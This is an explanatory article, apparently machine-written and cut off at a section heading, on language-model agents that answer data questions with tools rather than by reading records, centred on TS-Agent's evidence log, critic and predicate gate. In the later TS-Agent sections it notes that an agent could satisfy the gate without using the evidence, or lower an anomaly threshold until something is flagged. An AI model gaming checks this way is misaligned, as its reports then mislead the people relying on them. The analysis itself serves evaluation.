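# Tool-calling agents that compute answers from data: operators, evidence caches and verifiable observations

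## How an agent answers a question about data with tools

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Training on a very large body of text sets the numbers inside the model, called weights, and many facts end up stored in them as a side effect. Anthropic's teaching page *Parametric memory and context* calls this built-in knowledge parametric memory. It does not include a particular shop's orders from March, so to answer a question about them, the model must receive the records, or a result computed from them, in its input.

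That input must fit in the context window, which is all the text a model can refer to while it generates a response, including the response itself. Anthropic's *Context windows* likens it to working memory. Developers measure its size in tokens, the word pieces that a model reads and writes. The current Claude models have room for a million tokens, enough for many thousands of order records, but Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the window fills.

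A model can get from the records to an answer in two ways. In direct in-context reasoning, the prompt includes the records as text, and the model works out the answer in the text it writes, without help from any other program. In tool-based computation, the model receives descriptions of tools, such as a database query or a function that calculates a mean, and writes requests to use them. Ordinary software fetches the records and does the calculations, and the model writes its answer from the results. An agent here is the model together with the software that runs this exchange until there is an answer.

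A tool call is a request that gives the name of a tool and the arguments to run it with, in a format that software can parse. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* gives the example of a question about the weather in Paris. The model produces the weather tool's name with "Paris" as the location, the application looks up the temperature, and the model writes a sentence with the returned figure. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." When a developer supplies a tool, the model gets the developer's description of it and, after a call, whatever the tool returns, but it doesn't see the tool's code.

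An observation is the output a tool returns, called "tool call output" in OpenAI's documentation and "tool result" in Anthropic's. Some tools are deterministic operators, which are programs such as a filter, a count or a mean that always return the same output for the same input and arguments. Anyone with the same records can therefore check a result by rerunning the operator and confirming that the output matches. A web search is not deterministic because its results may change from day to day.

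### An invented example: six orders in March

Suppose a customer placed six orders in March, for 120, 540, 610, 75, 980 and 500 pounds. A manager asks, "How many of this customer's March orders were over 500 pounds, and what was their mean?" An agent with four simple tools could answer like this.

| Step | Tool call | Observation | Stored as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | `get_orders(customer="C17", month="March")` | 120, 540, 610, 75, 980, 500 | `march_orders` |
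| Filter | `filter(march_orders, amount > 500)` | 540, 610, 980 | `large_orders` |
| Count | `count(large_orders)` | 3 | `large_count` |
| Mean | `mean(large_orders)` | 710 | `large_mean` |

The final sentence might then be: "The customer placed three orders over £500 in March, with a mean value of £710."

The model picked the tools, filled in their arguments and wrote the sentence. Software did the rest, including the arithmetic (540 + 610 + 980 = 2,130, divided by 3). The last column is an evidence cache, a store of retrieved records and results that the agent can reuse. If the manager next asks for the largest of those orders, the agent can start from `large_orders` without fetching anything again. A colleague can also rerun the last step if the manager doubts the 710.

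With only six numbers, a current model would almost certainly get the same answer by reading them directly from the prompt. Direct reading goes wrong on longer and messier records.

Taken literally, "over 500" excludes the order for exactly £500. But people often use the phrase loosely, and perhaps the manager is thinking of a discount the shop gives on orders of £500 or more. In that case the filter should have been `amount >= 500`, which returns 4 orders with a total of £2,630 and a mean of £657.50. Every operator runs correctly with either filter, so the agent can't tell from the arithmetic which one the manager meant. The word "their" is also ambiguous. If it refers to all six March orders, the mean is about £470.83.

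The specification is the formal statement of which records to select and which operation to apply. If it is wrong, executing it exactly does not correct it. A survey by Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, makes a related distinction between numerical slips and misread instructions. It describes a slip as an error that enters at one step of a solution, whereas a misread instruction can act as a wrong starting point that later steps build on. The survey describes the contribution of tools narrowly, saying that they can make "selected operations executable". Someone or something still has to select the operations, and in the example the model did. The tool call records that choice, so the manager can see the condition `amount > 500` in the filter step and correct it.

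### Where the design came from

The alternation of calls and observations in the example owes much to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, October 2022). Until then, researchers had mostly studied chain-of-thought prompting separately from choosing actions, such as search queries or moves in a game. In chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer but can draw only on its weights and the prompt. *ReAct* combines reasoning and acting in one sequence: a thought, an action, an observation, then another thought. Formally, it enlarges the agent's set of possible actions $A$ to $A \cup L$, where $L$ is the space of language. A thought is an element of $L$, so it changes nothing in the outside world and brings back no observation, but it joins the context and can influence the next action.

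Yao and colleagues tested ReAct by giving PaLM-540B, a large Google model, a basic Wikipedia search tool and a handful of worked examples. On Fever, a test of checking factual claims, ReAct's accuracy was 60.9%, against 56.3% for chain-of-thought. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from two or more Wikipedia passages, ReAct did slightly worse, 27.4% against 29.4%. The team also reviewed 200 HotpotQA transcripts by hand. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of chain-of-thought's failures and none of ReAct's. But faulty reasoning, including getting stuck in repeated steps, accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures and 16% of chain-of-thought's.

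Researchers also disagree about why ReAct helps. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) examined sequential decision tasks such as AlfWorld, a text game, and attributed success to the close similarity between the prompt's worked examples and the task, not to the interleaving of thoughts with actions. This is a serious objection to ReAct as a way to improve planning, but it is weaker for questions about private records, because the agent must fetch the data whether or not the interleaved thoughts help.

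ReAct let models fetch information but left the calculating to them. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022), short for program-aided language models, gives the calculating to a Python interpreter. The model reads a word problem and writes a short Python program for it, with variable names that match the things in the problem. The interpreter runs the program once, and its output is the answer. The worked examples in the prompt leave out final answers because the model never has to produce one.

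Their main result used Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Codex solved 72.0% with PAL and 65.6% with chain-of-thought. Gao and colleagues then made the test harder by replacing one number in each problem with a random integer of up to seven digits. PAL still solved about 61%, while chain-of-thought fell to a little over 20%. In 16 of 25 cases they examined, the chain-of-thought text was nearly identical for the small and the large numbers, which suggests that the model understood the problem but got the arithmetic wrong. PAL also lost about ten points. Python adds seven-digit numbers correctly, so that loss must come from the programs or from the altered problems.

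These scores are from 2022, and current models solve grade-school problems with or without an interpreter. The condition that Gao and colleagues attached to their result still applies: the computation is accurate "given the correctly generated program". Another of their tasks is similar to the orders example. Each problem lists household objects and food, and the model has to count, say, the vegetables. It writes down the vegetables with their quantities, and the program adds them up. PAL scored 96.7% on this task, against 73.0% for chain-of-thought. The model still has to classify a cauliflower as a vegetable and exclude a fridge, just as it has to choose between "over 500" and "500 or more" in the orders example.

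Researchers applied a similar approach to tables in the same months. *Binding Language Models in Symbolic Languages* (Cheng, Xie et al., 2022) introduced Binder, a system that translates a question about a table into a Python or SQL program that a deterministic interpreter executes. On WikiTableQuestions, a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia tables, Codex answered 48.7% of the questions correctly when it read the table directly, 61.1% when it wrote ordinary SQL and 64.6% with Binder.

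The extra few points came from letting the program call the language model when SQL alone cannot express the question. For example, a table of shirts may list the country of manufacture but not the continent. If the question is about shirts from North America, a Binder program calls the model to label each country yes or no, then carries on as usual. So a Binder program can contain steps that are not deterministic operators. On the benchmark's development set, SQL beat direct reading by 68.4% to 53.4% on questions that annotators had been able to write in SQL. On the other questions, direct reading scored 40.3%, SQL 31.2% and Binder 41.3%. The advantage of computing the answer therefore depended on whether the question translated well into a program.

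All three systems used prompts to get models to call tools, without special training. According to *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), developers trained models on examples of correct tool calls from 2023, and since 2024 they have increasingly used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for whole sequences of calls that succeed. The major providers now build tool calling into their interfaces.

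They also share a standard for linking AI applications to tools and data, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* reports that the company later gave MCP to a foundation it had set up with its rival OpenAI and the payments company Block. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), in *Two Years of MCP Builders*, count more than 700 million downloads of MCP's developer kits in the 30 days to November 23, 2026, up from about 90 million a month a year earlier. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that MCP tool calls from ChatGPT users in August were 98 times their January level. These figures cover every sort of tool, from sending email to controlling robots, so they show how widely MCP is used but not how accurately agents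 answer questions about data.

### Three claims for computing instead of reading

Advocates of tool-based computation make three claims in its favor, any one of which could be true without the others.

The most familiar advantage of tools is that agents make fewer numerical errors with them. PAL's results on large numbers are direct evidence for this, at least for a 2022 model. An interpreter does not drop digits, so the size of the advantage depends on how often the model would have dropped them. It should therefore shrink as models get better at arithmetic and grow with the number of records they must combine.

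Another claim is that people, or other software, can check the answers. Cheng and colleagues argue that an explicit program helps a human find the fault when an answer is wrong. *TS-Agent* (2025), which describes an agent for analysing time series (measurements in order of time), makes checking part of the system. The agent records all its intermediate results in an evidence log, and a verification step rejects a final conclusion that the log does not support. This claim could be true even if the first one is false. An agent that is no more accurate than a model reading the raw records may still be the better choice for an auditor, who can see that it filtered on `amount > 500` and can object. Checking whether a log supports the sentence written from it is harder than recalculating a mean.

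The last claim is that computing an answer with tools costs less than having the model read the data directly. Providers charge by the token, and a tool can return a count over a year of orders as a single number, while direct reading needs every order in the prompt. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* argues that passing intermediate results through the context window makes agents slower and more expensive, and that agents can use fewer tokens by running code. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling*, a guide to letting a model write code that coordinates several tools, is more guarded. It says such code can reduce the tool output entering the context, "but the effect depends on the task", and recommends measuring it against ordinary tool calls.

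The caution seems right, because tools add expense and extra steps. OpenAI bills the descriptions of available tools as input tokens. According to Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, tool definitions and results together can sometimes take up more than 50,000 tokens before an agent reads a request. Each call also adds at least one round trip between the model and the software.

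Reading the six March orders directly would clearly take fewer tokens than using tools, because the amounts fit on one line and the descriptions of four tools do not. The agent in the example would not necessarily save tokens with 60,000 orders either, because its retrieval step returned every amount to the model. To save tokens, the software would have to keep the records outside the context window and return only a reference to them, or filter and count them before returning anything.

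## Why models make mistakes when they read the records themselves

Suppose the manager pastes a year of orders into the prompt and asks how many were over £500 and what their mean value was. Without tools, the model has to do all the work in the text it writes. It must find each relevant order, and it can skip one or use one twice. It must decide whether the order qualifies, which is easy for an amount but harder if the question is whether a customer's message was a complaint. It must update a count and a total from one order to the next, and a mistake in either carries into its later values. It must also add and divide correctly.

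A program keeps a count with a loop and two variables, but a language model has no variables. It does a fixed amount of computation for each token, using the earlier contents of its context window. If it writes "212 so far", later steps can look that up. Otherwise the count exists, if at all, only in the numerical states inside the network.

### How a model handles numbers

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens before the model reads it. According to *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left and puts any one or two leftover digits in their own token. It splits 1234567 into 123, 456 and 7, whereas a person would write 1,234,567. The token 456 is worth 4,560 in that number but only 456 in 123456. Gemini 2.5 appears to use one token per digit.

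*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026), a review with its own measurements, attributes a well-known error to the way numbers are split into tokens. Models judged 9.11 to be larger than 9.9 because, after the shared "9.", the remaining tokens are 11 and 9, and 11 is the larger whole number. The network represents each token as a list of numbers learned in training, and nothing guarantees that the list for 10 falls between those for 9 and 11.

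To see how this affects arithmetic, Bie and colleagues had several models add pairs of random numbers, 100 pairs at every length from one digit to 100, and asked for only the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer, except for a version of Gemini that could run code. Most errors were of two kinds. In a misalignment, the model added the numbers as if one of them were shifted a few places. In a close carry error, it carried a one from a column that added up to 9, or failed to carry from a column that added up to 10. Together these account for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 62.9% of GPT-5's.

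GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, so that no short token was left over. This suggests that the tokenizer contributes to the errors, but models with one token per digit made more misalignment errors overall, so splitting numbers into single digits doesn't solve the problem. The carry errors seemed more random. If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets a sum with $n$ close carries right with probability $(1-p)^n$, and this formula often matched where the first carry error occurred. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) also attributes most addition errors to carries, and finds that the column totals inside the model are usually correct.

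*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) studies how Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, adds three-digit numbers. Most of the model's errors were in the hundreds digit. The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that predict a quantity from the model's internal states. Probes on the last layers predicted with over 90% accuracy which hundreds digit the model was about to write. Other probes predicted the correct digit about as well, even though the model got many of the test sums wrong.

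Sun and colleagues argue that the probes were not doing the addition themselves, because they could read the two original numbers from an early layer but the correct sum only from a much later one. They conclude only that the states contain partial, noisy information about the right answer, and that the model sometimes fails to turn it into output.

Comparing the two readings gave an error detector that was right more than 90% of the time, but half the answers in the test set were wrong. If a model got only 1% of its sums wrong, a 90% accurate detector would raise roughly ten false alarms for every real error, and recalculating the sum is easier than using the detector.

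### Single sums are mostly a solved problem

Current models are much better at isolated arithmetic than their reputation suggests. *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025), an informal check, gave models seven multiplications, the hardest being nine digits by nine. In the June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all 35 answers right over five rounds. A year earlier, no model was marked correct on the hardest problem, but JavaScript had rounded the product in the answer key, so a correct answer could have been marked wrong.

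*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that frontier models stayed above 50% accuracy through eight-digit multiplication and that every model it tested failed at 15 digits, although models could handle large numbers when adding. Accuracy also depends heavily on whether the model can write out its working. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that without written working, most models solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications, but even frontier models cannot solve five-digit ones.

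Shop orders rarely involve 15-digit numbers. For questions about ordinary records, the aggregation load (the number of separate records the model must combine) matters more than the length of the numbers.

### Easy records, hard totals

*Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) tested this with items that all sixteen models in the study had classified correctly one at a time. The models did eight tasks, such as counting the positive reviews in a set or the names of people across many sentences. Each prompt contained between 2 and 2,000 items, and an answer scored only if the total was exactly right.

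Average success was above 60% with fewer than 50 items on every task except summing the answers to arithmetic problems. It dropped noticeably beyond 200 items. No model exceeded 40% at 1,000 items, and all were below 20% at 2,000. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, averaging about 80% over all sizes, but most of their successes came from the smaller sets.

Exact scoring penalizes small error rates heavily on long lists. A model that classifies 99.9% of items correctly has a 90% chance of classifying 100 items without a mistake, but only a 14% chance with 2,000. Someone who wants to know roughly what share of reviews are positive could accept an error of two in 2,000. The test also capped output at 20,000 tokens, or ten per item on the longest list, so some of the sharp drop in accuracy may come from that limit.

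More items also make the prompt longer, and long prompts are known to cause problems. To separate the two effects, Chen and colleagues padded each item with irrelevant sentences about grass and sky, raising its average length from 136 to 326 tokens. Success rates hardly changed. Across all the experiments, success had a rank correlation of −0.61 with the number of items and −0.37 with prompt length. Among prompts with the same number of items, the correlation with length almost disappeared. The team did not test extremely long inputs, where length might matter more. Within the range they tested, developers who split a job into batches should consider the number of records as well as the number of tokens.

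We can't tell from the results so far which step fails. The benchmark *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to isolating it. It takes short texts from ten classification datasets, gives each a date and a user, and joins them into documents of up to four million tokens. The questions ask, for example, which label is most common, or whether a label became more frequent after a certain date. The score for a numerical answer is multiplied by 0.75 for each unit of error, so a count that is off by one still scores 75%.

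| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 |

GPT-5.2 scores below GPT-5 largely because it refuses to answer more often. At 256,000 tokens it attempted only 32% of the questions and got 52.8% of those right, while GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 44.5% right. The benchmark gives no credit for a refusal, though a manager might well prefer one to a wrong figure.

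Bertsch and colleagues then wrote the correct label beside every item, so the models no longer had to classify the items themselves. This raised four models' scores by 0.79 to 10.9 points, and the gain was not consistently larger in longer documents. Misclassifying individual texts therefore explains only a small part of the failure. Most of it comes from errors in finding the right items and adding them up.

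Finding the records can also be hard. The other half of Oolong uses transcripts of hours-long Dungeons & Dragons games, with questions such as how many dice rolls there were. Players joke, digress and return to the same event later. GPT-5 scored 58.7 on transcripts of one episode and 36.5 on transcripts of three. A simple agent with text search and code execution scored 16 to 18 points lower than GPT-5 reading the transcripts directly.

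These models are no longer the newest, but newer ones have the same weakness. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (October 2026) reports that frontier models have still not saturated the classification half of Oolong, and that performance begins to degrade at about 40,000 tokens when models read the data directly.

### Skipped records and lost counts

If small, scattered misreadings were the main problem, models should do well on questions where such errors can't change the answer. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) tested this in a follow-up, *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* They gave fifteen models 2,000 easy items, 1,100 with one label and 900 with the other, and asked only which label was more common. Even a model that misread one item in ten at random would pick the wrong label only about once in a billion tries.

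The models did far worse than that, and their accuracy depended heavily on the order of the items. Every model's accuracy on the same 2,000 items varied by at least 40 percentage points between its best and worst order. The gap was 40 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which averaged 81.7%, and 90 points for Llama 4 Maverick. Models generally did best when the majority items came first, and more than half did worst when those items were in the middle.

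The team read all 222 available reasoning traces (the text a model writes before its answer) from runs that ended in a wrong label. In 72% of them, the model mainly went through items from the start of the list and stopped within the first 200. When the items with the minority label come first, such a model reads only those items and bases its answer on them. The traces may not reflect everything the network computes, but they fit the pattern of errors well.

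This also explains an apparent conflict with the team's earlier paper, which found that shuffling the items made little difference. A random shuffle mixes the labels evenly, so the first 200 items are a fair sample of the rest. But real records are seldom shuffled. Orders are usually sorted by date, and if large ones cluster before Christmas, a model that stops reading in March will underestimate how many there are.

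A model can also miscount items when it has read all of them. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave 205 models a string of identical items, such as the letter "a" repeated with commas between, and asked how many there were. Each model whose limit they could measure was almost always exact up to a certain length and then failed abruptly. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5's limit was 317. The limit depended heavily on the separator. One frontier model could count to 89 with commas but only to 19 with section signs.

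Dai and Fan tracked the count inside six open models. Past the limit, a signal in the early layers still rose as the string got longer, but the later layers no longer turned it into the right answer. Similarly, Gemma 2 2B had useful information about a sum inside the network but still gave the wrong output.

Orders are easier to count than identical letters because each has a number or date, so the model can write "up to order 4417: 212" and find its place again. On tasks where the running value had a label like this, three models handled loads up to several times their counting limits. Counting errors probably don't all have the same cause. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) points out that explanations based on tokens and attention don't predict that different model families give their own characteristic wrong numbers for the same list, or that lists of words that split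 into more tokens can be easier to count.

### What longer reasoning repairs, and what it costs

Many models now have a setting for how much they reason before answering. Ni measured its effect on Gemini 3 with Number Cookbook, a benchmark of basic operations on integers, decimals, fractions and scientific notation. Moving from the minimal to the high setting raised the average number of tokens per request from 293 to 6,247, a factor of 21.3. Accuracy rose from 63.4% to 85.0% on the benchmark's longer numbers but fell from 92.5% to 86.4% on the shorter ones.

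The gain on long numbers came mostly from procedural tasks such as addition, which improved by 28.7 points, while comparing and converting numbers improved by 9.3. This makes sense if the model uses its written reasoning to keep track of carries and intermediate results. Written reasoning can't change how the tokenizer splits a number, and it gives the model more chances to make mistakes on problems it already gets right. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which Ni tested without such a comparison, got only 40.2% and 50.0% on the longer numbers.

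Reasoning helps less with aggregation. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off. Turning it on used a median of 224 times as many tokens, but the median change in how far the models could count was zero. The models were counting identical letters, which is close to a worst case because a note can't be tied to a place in the string. But on Oolong, where the items are all different, a higher reasoning setting still helped GPT-5-nano little on documents beyond 64,000 tokens, though it did help on shorter ones. Gemini 3 Pro ran out of output tokens on 45% of the classification questions at 256,000 tokens and returned nothing.

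Reasoning seems to work when the model goes through the whole list. In the majority-label test, Chen and colleagues checked which item numbers appeared in 822 reasoning traces from four models. Of these, 671 contained fewer than a quarter of the 2,000 item numbers. Only 30 contained all of them, and 29 of those led to the right answer. Those 30 runs may have been easier for other reasons, so the comparison doesn't prove that full coverage caused the success. Prompts that stressed the need to process every item, or suggested counting in batches, brought no consistent improvement.

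*Counting on Thinking* (2026) found that the work of counting through written reasoning grows with the number of items to revisit, and that the model repeats this work on every trial. At ten tokens per record, going through 60,000 orders one by one would take 600,000 tokens of output, in addition to the tokens in the orders themselves. A second question about the same orders could take as many again, unless the model's notes from the first happened to contain the answer.

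## The agent loop: question, tool call, observation, answer

To avoid rereading the records for every question, an agent can leave them with the software and request only the results it needs. *TS-Agent*, which JPMorgan researchers released in October 2025 and revised in April 2026, does this with time series such as share prices or hourly temperatures. Its prompt contains the question and the tool descriptions, but not the series.

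Before step $k$, the agent's state consists of the question $q$, the trace $\tau_{1:k-1}$ of its earlier thoughts and actions, and the evidence log $\mathcal{L}_{k-1}$, a simple evidence cache that holds all observations so far. The step itself is:

$$\theta_k = f_{\text{LLM}}(q, \tau_{1:k-1}, \mathcal{L}_{k-1}), \qquad a_k = (t_k, \alpha_k), \qquad o_k = t_k(X; \alpha_k)$$

The model writes a thought $\theta_k$, for example that it should check for a trend. It then chooses an action $a_k$, made up of a tool $t_k$ and arguments $\alpha_k$. The software runs the tool on the series $X$ and adds the observation $o_k$ to the log. In the orders example, $X$ would be the table of orders, $t_k$ the filter and $\alpha_k$ the condition `amount > 500`. Only the tools have direct access to $X$, so the model can learn about the data only from their output and from any details in the question.

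The loop continues until the model classifies the evidence as sufficient or the question as undecidable. A proposed answer must then pass a final check, the quality gate. If the agent reaches its step limit without passing, it abstains by returning a failure message that lists what is missing.

### The tools

The revised version sorts its tools into six groups.

| Group | What it does | Examples |
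|---|---|---|
| Summarize | Reduces a series, or part of one, to statistics | mean, quantile, rolling standard deviation |
| Extract | Makes a new series from the data | a date range, four equal segments, hourly values averaged by day |
| Query | Looks up a value, time or duration | time of the maximum, total time above a threshold |
| Detect | Assigns a label or locates an event | trend direction, seasonality, anomalies, change points |
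| Predict | Forecasts later values | forecast over a chosen horizon |
| Relate | Compares two series | correlation, similarity of shape, Granger causality |

Granger causality, despite its name, tests only whether the past of one series helps predict another. Every tool's output has a fixed type, such as a number, a label or a series, so the agent can pass it to the next tool. For example, the agent can extract one week of a series and then compute its mean.

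When no tool fits, the agent can describe one in words, such as a "volatility-adjusted moving average", and `custom_tool` generates a function for it. Nobody has tested a function that a model generates during a run, whereas the developers can test `quantile_value` once for all users.

The detection tools also need more care than the summaries. Calculating the mean of 24 numbers requires no cutoff, but whether a series that rises by 1% in a month is "up" or "flat" depends on one set inside the tool. The anomaly detector takes its threshold as an argument, so the model can affect what counts as an anomaly.

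### The critic, and a wrong tool

After each action, the agent calls the same language model with a different prompt to critique the action. The critique covers whether the tool suited the goal, whether the output is plausible given the earlier evidence, and whether the log now holds enough to answer the question. The agent passes the critique to the next step.

The JPMorgan team gives an example in which the agent must use a month of hourly data from two solar panels to find the weeks when cloudy weather reduced each panel's output. The agent treats clouds as anomalies and passes both series to `anomaly_classifier`, which accepts only one at a time and returns an error. The feedback includes the correct usage, and on the second attempt the tool finds no anomalies for the first panel and one, at point 388, for the second. The critic then suggests dividing the month into weeks. The agent does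 this, compares the weekly means and correctly identifies the second week for the first panel and the second and fourth weeks for the second panel.

The anomaly detector worked as intended, but it is designed to find isolated odd points, and a cloudy week is a long run of low values. Hour 388 falls in the third week. Every computation would have been exact, but an agent that relied on the detector would have named the wrong week for the second panel and no week for the first.

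One successful example doesn't show how often a critic helps. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how well ten agents check their own solutions to command-line tasks. When an agent's check reported an error, the solution was wrong 92.65% of the time. But the checks caught only 61.43% of the incorrect solutions, and only 51.52% of the solutions that passed were correct. That last figure is low partly because the tasks were hard and most first attempts were wrong. Still, these results suggest giving a critic's objections more weight than its approval.

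The survey of complex problem solving by Cai and colleagues finds that self-correction without outside information has mixed and often negative effects, whereas external verification or stronger feedback improved results in every comparison it lists. TS-Agent's critic falls between these two cases. It is the same model as the reasoner and may share its blind spots, but it also sees error messages and tool outputs, which the model did not generate. This outside information may not be enough, because *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026), a study of an enterprise agent, suggests that a model judging its own output does worse than an independent observer even when software recomputes the results for it.

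### Required predicates and the final gate

The final gate does not depend on the critic's opinion. Keyword rules turn the question into a task type, a format for the answer and a set $\mathcal{R}$ of required predicates, which are facts that the evidence must establish. After $k$ steps, the covered set $C_k$ contains the predicates that some entry in the log verifies, and the gap set contains the rest:

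$$G_k = \mathcal{R} \setminus C_k$$

The team's example is the question "In which part of the time series does the anomaly occur?" It matches a rule for locating anomalies, which requires the predicates `has_anomaly` and `anomaly_segment`, whose value is beginning, middle or end. Suppose the series has 300 points and the model tries to answer immediately.

| Agent's step | Evidence in the log | Gap set | Gate's output |
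|---|---|---|---|
| Proposes "end" | none | `has_anomaly`, `anomaly_segment` | reject, both missing |
| Runs `anomaly_classifier` | anomaly at points 130–137 | `anomaly_segment` | – |
| Runs `segment_series` with three segments | middle segment is points 101–200 | empty | – |
| Proposes "middle" | as above | empty | accept |

The gate accepts an answer if it has the right format, the gap set is empty and the log contains no contradictions, such as two different labels for the same seasonality. Otherwise it returns the reasons for rejection to the model, which continues gathering evidence. A guess made without a tool call can't pass, and anyone can read the gate's rules.

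Keyword rules only work for wordings their authors expected. "Did anything odd happen towards the end?" is a question about an anomaly, but it doesn't contain the word "anomaly". The predicates also specify only the kind of evidence needed, so the agent can satisfy them with evidence the user didn't want. For the manager's question about orders, a rule might require a count and a mean, and the agent could satisfy it by filtering on either `amount > 500` or `amount >= 500`.

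Another weakness of the anomaly question is that it assumes there is an anomaly. If the detector finds none, `has_anomaly` stays in the gap set and the gate keeps rejecting answers. The agent can then lower the detector's threshold until it flags something. A careful analyst would sometimes answer that the series has no anomaly, but the rule allows only "beginning", "middle" and "end".

### How much the tools helped

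The main test was *TimeSeriesExam* (Cai, Choudhry and colleagues, 2024), which has 104 question templates written with time-series experts. Each answer option has a program that generates a random series for which that option is true, so the correct answers don't depend on anyone's reading of a chart. The JPMorgan team used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, both as the agent's model and as a baseline that read the series as text.

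| Category | Typical question | Reading text | TS-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern recognition | Is the mean stable over time? | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| Noise | Is this series a random walk? | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| Anomalies | What type of anomaly is present? | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Similarity | Do these two series have similar patterns? | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Causality | Does one series Granger-cause the other? | 0.36 | 0.55 |

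*OpenTSLM TeeMoE* (2026) lists the number of questions per category in a corrected edition of the exam. Weighted by those counts, overall accuracy rises from about 38% to about 64%. Both results come from the same model, so the improvement must come from the rest of the system or from the way the baseline received the data.

The comparison depends heavily on the baseline. The exam's standard text format cuts values to one decimal place, even though the series have small magnitudes, while TS-Agent's tools work on the original numbers. Cai and colleagues also found that models generally did better with a plot than with text. *OpenTSLM TeeMoE* cites a score of 73% for GPT-4o reported elsewhere, which is higher than the agent's score in any category. The JPMorgan team's baselines, taken from earlier work, put GPT-4o between 0.29 and 0.65, depending on the category. Even by those lower figures,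 GPT-4o without tools beat the agent on noise and similarity.

Deciding whether two series have a fixed correlation seems well suited to a tool. On this task in a benchmark of basic time-series features, TS-Agent scored an F1 of 0.53, while the agent's own model scored 0.77 by reading the series as text. (F1 combines the share of true cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive answers that are right.) The correlation tool returns an exact coefficient, but the agent must still turn a coefficient of, say, 0.3 into a yes or a no, and it may have gone wrong there. It also scored only 0.25 on classifying volatility, even though one of its tools calculates volatility directly.

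The baselines on this benchmark vary widely too. GPT-4, a larger and older model, scored 0.48 on fixed correlation, well below GPT-4o-mini.

The April revision also reruns the tests with the critic or the gate removed. It shows the accuracies in a chart without printing the numbers, so it is hard to tell exactly how much either one contributes. This matters because the critic adds a model call after every action.

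GPT-4o-mini was a deliberately modest choice, and stronger models need less help. TS-Agent scored 0.60 on MMTS-Bench, a newer collection of 2,424 questions. *MMTS-BENCH* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.61 for GPT-4o and 0.74 for GPT-5 when those models only read the series as text.

### Right answers without the data

High accuracy doesn't prove that a model used the data at all. Merrill, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Still Struggle to Zero-shot Reason about Time Series*, state what a fair question requires. If $x$ is the series, $Q$ the question and $A^+$ the correct answer, then

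$$p(A^+ \mid x, Q) \gg p(A^+ \mid Q)$$

The correct answer should be much more probable for a model that has the series than for one that has only the question. The first set of questions failed this test badly. GPT-4 had invented scenarios, such as a coffee shop's sales over a day, and written code to generate the data, as well as "what if" questions with four options. Without the series, models scored 78% to 92%. GPT-4 scored 92.6% without it and 92.3% with it.

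The researchers then wrote questions that compare two series and removed almost half of them because GPT-3.5 could answer them without seeing either series. On the remaining questions, most models fell to about 25%, the level of random guessing, but GPT-4 still scored 51.3% without the data and 52.7% with it. People scored 67%. For a further test, the researchers took 144 of these questions and added wrong options that resembled the right one but had different numbers. GPT-4 scored 28.4% with or without the series, and people scored 61.7%. GPT-4 had probably been recognizing the sort of answer it would write itself.

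TS-Agent scored 80.5% on the one-series questions and 57.3% on the two-series questions. *TS-Agent* presents the second result as authentic reasoning over the data and argues that the gate prevents answers from leaked knowledge. This claim is too strong, because the agent's model also reads the question and the options. It could pick the option that sounds most plausible, run tools until the required predicates are covered, and pass. The gate guarantees that the log contains the right kind of evidence, but not that the model based its answer on it.

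The scores also don't show whether the agent's answers depend on the data. On one-series questions, the agent scored slightly below the 82.6% that LLaMA-13B, a small open model, reached without any data. On two-series questions, it scored six points higher than GPT-4 did without data. A better test would be to give the agent series from a different question and see whether its accuracy drops to chance.

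Researchers now check new benchmarks for this problem before publishing them. When Yin and colleagues had a model write questions from real series in a single step, models could answer about 57% of them without the series. A staged process reduced this to 44%, and expert review to 35%, just below the 37.5% expected from guessing. *QuAnTS* (2025) likewise reports near-random scores for models that get only the question. The risk is smaller with private records, because no model has memorized a particular shop's orders. But a model can still guess, usually correctly, that sales rose in December.

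### Fixed plans, loops and separate roles

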